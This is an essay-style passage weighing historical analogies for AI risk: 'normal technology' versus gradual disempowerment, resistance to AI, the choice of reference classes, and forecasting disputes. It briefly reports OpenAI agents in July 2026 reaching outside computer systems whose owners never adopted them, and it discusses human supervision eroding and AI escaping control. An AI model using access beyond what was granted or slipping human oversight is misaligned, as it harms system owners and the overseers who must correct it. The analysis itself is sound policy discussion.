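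The argument may still be circular. Michael Faraday's work on electricity, for example, did not endanger humanity in the nineteenth century, so it increased existential risk only if a later technology that depends on electricity could destroy humanity. People who doubt that AI could do this have no reason to count Faraday's work as evidence.

One reply is that existential risk always concerns a catastrophe that has not happened. Biological weapons have never destroyed civilisation, but people can still judge how close humanity is to danger and how well countries are cooperating to avoid it.

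This reply explains how a risk can exist without a past catastrophe, but it does not show a long historical trend. Before 1945 hardly anyone had reason to think that a new technology could threaten all of humanity, so the evidence for a trend is limited to nuclear weapons and perhaps engineered diseases, both from the past century. People have also gained protections, such as vaccines and telescopes that can find dangerous asteroids. Even a trend over 10,000 years would not show that speed is to blame, because it would include both farming, which spread slowly, and the atomic bomb, which arrived quickly.

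The nuclear example shows that one invention can create a new kind of danger within a few years, but it doesn't show that AI will do the same.

### Normal technology or gradual disempowerment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, over decades. They distinguish three stages, each with its own delays: inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and change how people worked. Hospitals and power companies have even more reason to adopt AI slowly, since their mistakes can kill people.

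They also doubt that greater intelligence would automatically give AI control. People can restrict what a system has access to, audit its decisions and build in ways to stop it, even without understanding everything it does. They expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. If they are right, the history of electricity and factories is a good guide, and there will be time to adapt.

Slow adoption offers less protection inside an AI company. OpenAI can give its researchers a new model the day it is ready, without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. In July 2026 its agents gained access to outside computer systems whose owners had never adopted the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right about the wider economy but still underestimate what could happen in a few laboratories.

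Even slow change could end badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people might lose influence without AI seizing power. In this scenario, companies replace workers and then managers because AI is cheaper and better. AI produces more of what people read and watch. Governments come to rely on AI for administration, and on taxes from AI companies instead of from workers. Institutions have served people partly because they depended on them, and this dependence would weaken everywhere at once. Each change would encourage the others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could lobby for laws that served the companies' own interests.

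Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that change may be gradual, but they disagree about whether people will keep supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to, because badly supervised AI would cost companies money. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to gradually reduce supervision, as organisations that wait for human decisions fall behind.

OpenAI's figures suggest that close supervision of AI agents is getting harder. Infobae reports that in October each OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who spent eight hours only checking that work would have about 84 minutes for each working day's worth. That may be enough for routine tasks, and other AI systems can help with the checking. But if the amount of work grew elevenfold again, the time would fall to less than eight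 minutes.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. In their account, each loss of influence leads to further losses, but people also notice what is happening and organise against it. How they react depends on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of very powerful AI could therefore cause strikes, bans or conflict before such AI exists. Jedlička calls such upheaval a social singularity.

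There is some evidence of such resistance. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. However, the Luddites also resisted, and soldiers defeated them. Resistance is most likely to succeed while companies and governments still need the people who resist. Jedlička's objection is therefore a reason to think people are less likely to lose power quietly in the near future, but it applies less well to a later stage in which AI has replaced most workers and soldiers. Conflict between those who resist and those they oppose could itself do serious harm.

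### Which past cases to use

People who accept the same history can still disagree about AI because they compare it with different parts of that history. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and the spread of computers. The table adds a comparison with working horses.

| Reference class | What happened to dependents | What it suggests for AI |
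|---|---|---|
| Computers, the internet and mobile phones | Most gained, but lost some privacy | Wide use of products from a few large companies |
| The Industrial Revolution | Many hand workers lost, and later generations gained | Years of hardship for some, which retraining and wage insurance could reduce |
| Nuclear weapons | Two cities destroyed, then no nuclear war | A risk of catastrophe that requires audits and international controls |
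| Working horses | Their number fell by 88 per cent | Lasting harm if people lose both their usefulness and their political power |

Makrehchi uses all three original comparisons and argues that no past change was a complete break, because societies eventually absorbed each one. His examples include the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492. But most of the indigenous population of the Americas died within about 150 years, so only the survivors and the colonists absorbed that change.

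The choice of reference class can easily outweigh everything else in a forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of severe, lasting harm to most people is 5 per cent if AI resembles computers, 30 per cent if it resembles the Industrial Revolution and 90 per cent if people are in the position of horses. Two people could agree about every historical fact and still disagree about which comparison is right. One who thinks the three are 70, 25 and 5 per cent likely to be right would put the overall chance of harm at 15.5 per cent, while one who thinks they are 20, 30 and 50 per cent likely would put it at 55 per cent.

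Fisher and Severini trace much of the disagreement to beliefs about how technology develops. A single technology usually improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it reaches its limits. Sceptics expect AI to follow this pattern. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that in technology as a whole, each new invention takes over before the last one reaches its limits, so progress keeps accelerating. The historian Henry Adams made a similar prediction in 1909. He extended a trend he had found in coal production and concluded that the pace of progress would become practically infinite by 2025 at the latest.

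Better data has not settled these disputes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, found that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same evidence. Answers also depend on the question. In one survey, AI researchers' median estimates were 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for machines fully automating human work.

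It is safer to use each past case only for the part of the problem it resembles. The history of CFCs is useful for estimating how long governments take to negotiate a treaty, and the history of hand spinners for judging whether displaced workers will receive help. Neither is much use for estimating the chance that AI will escape control, because CFCs and spinning machines could not make plans or copy themselves.

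MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that governments agree in advance on a sign that would call for a change of plan, as do Sarma and colleagues. The two groups independently suggest the same sign, AI doing half the work of AI research. Governments could not yet tell when this had happened, because AI companies choose what to measure and how much of it to publish.
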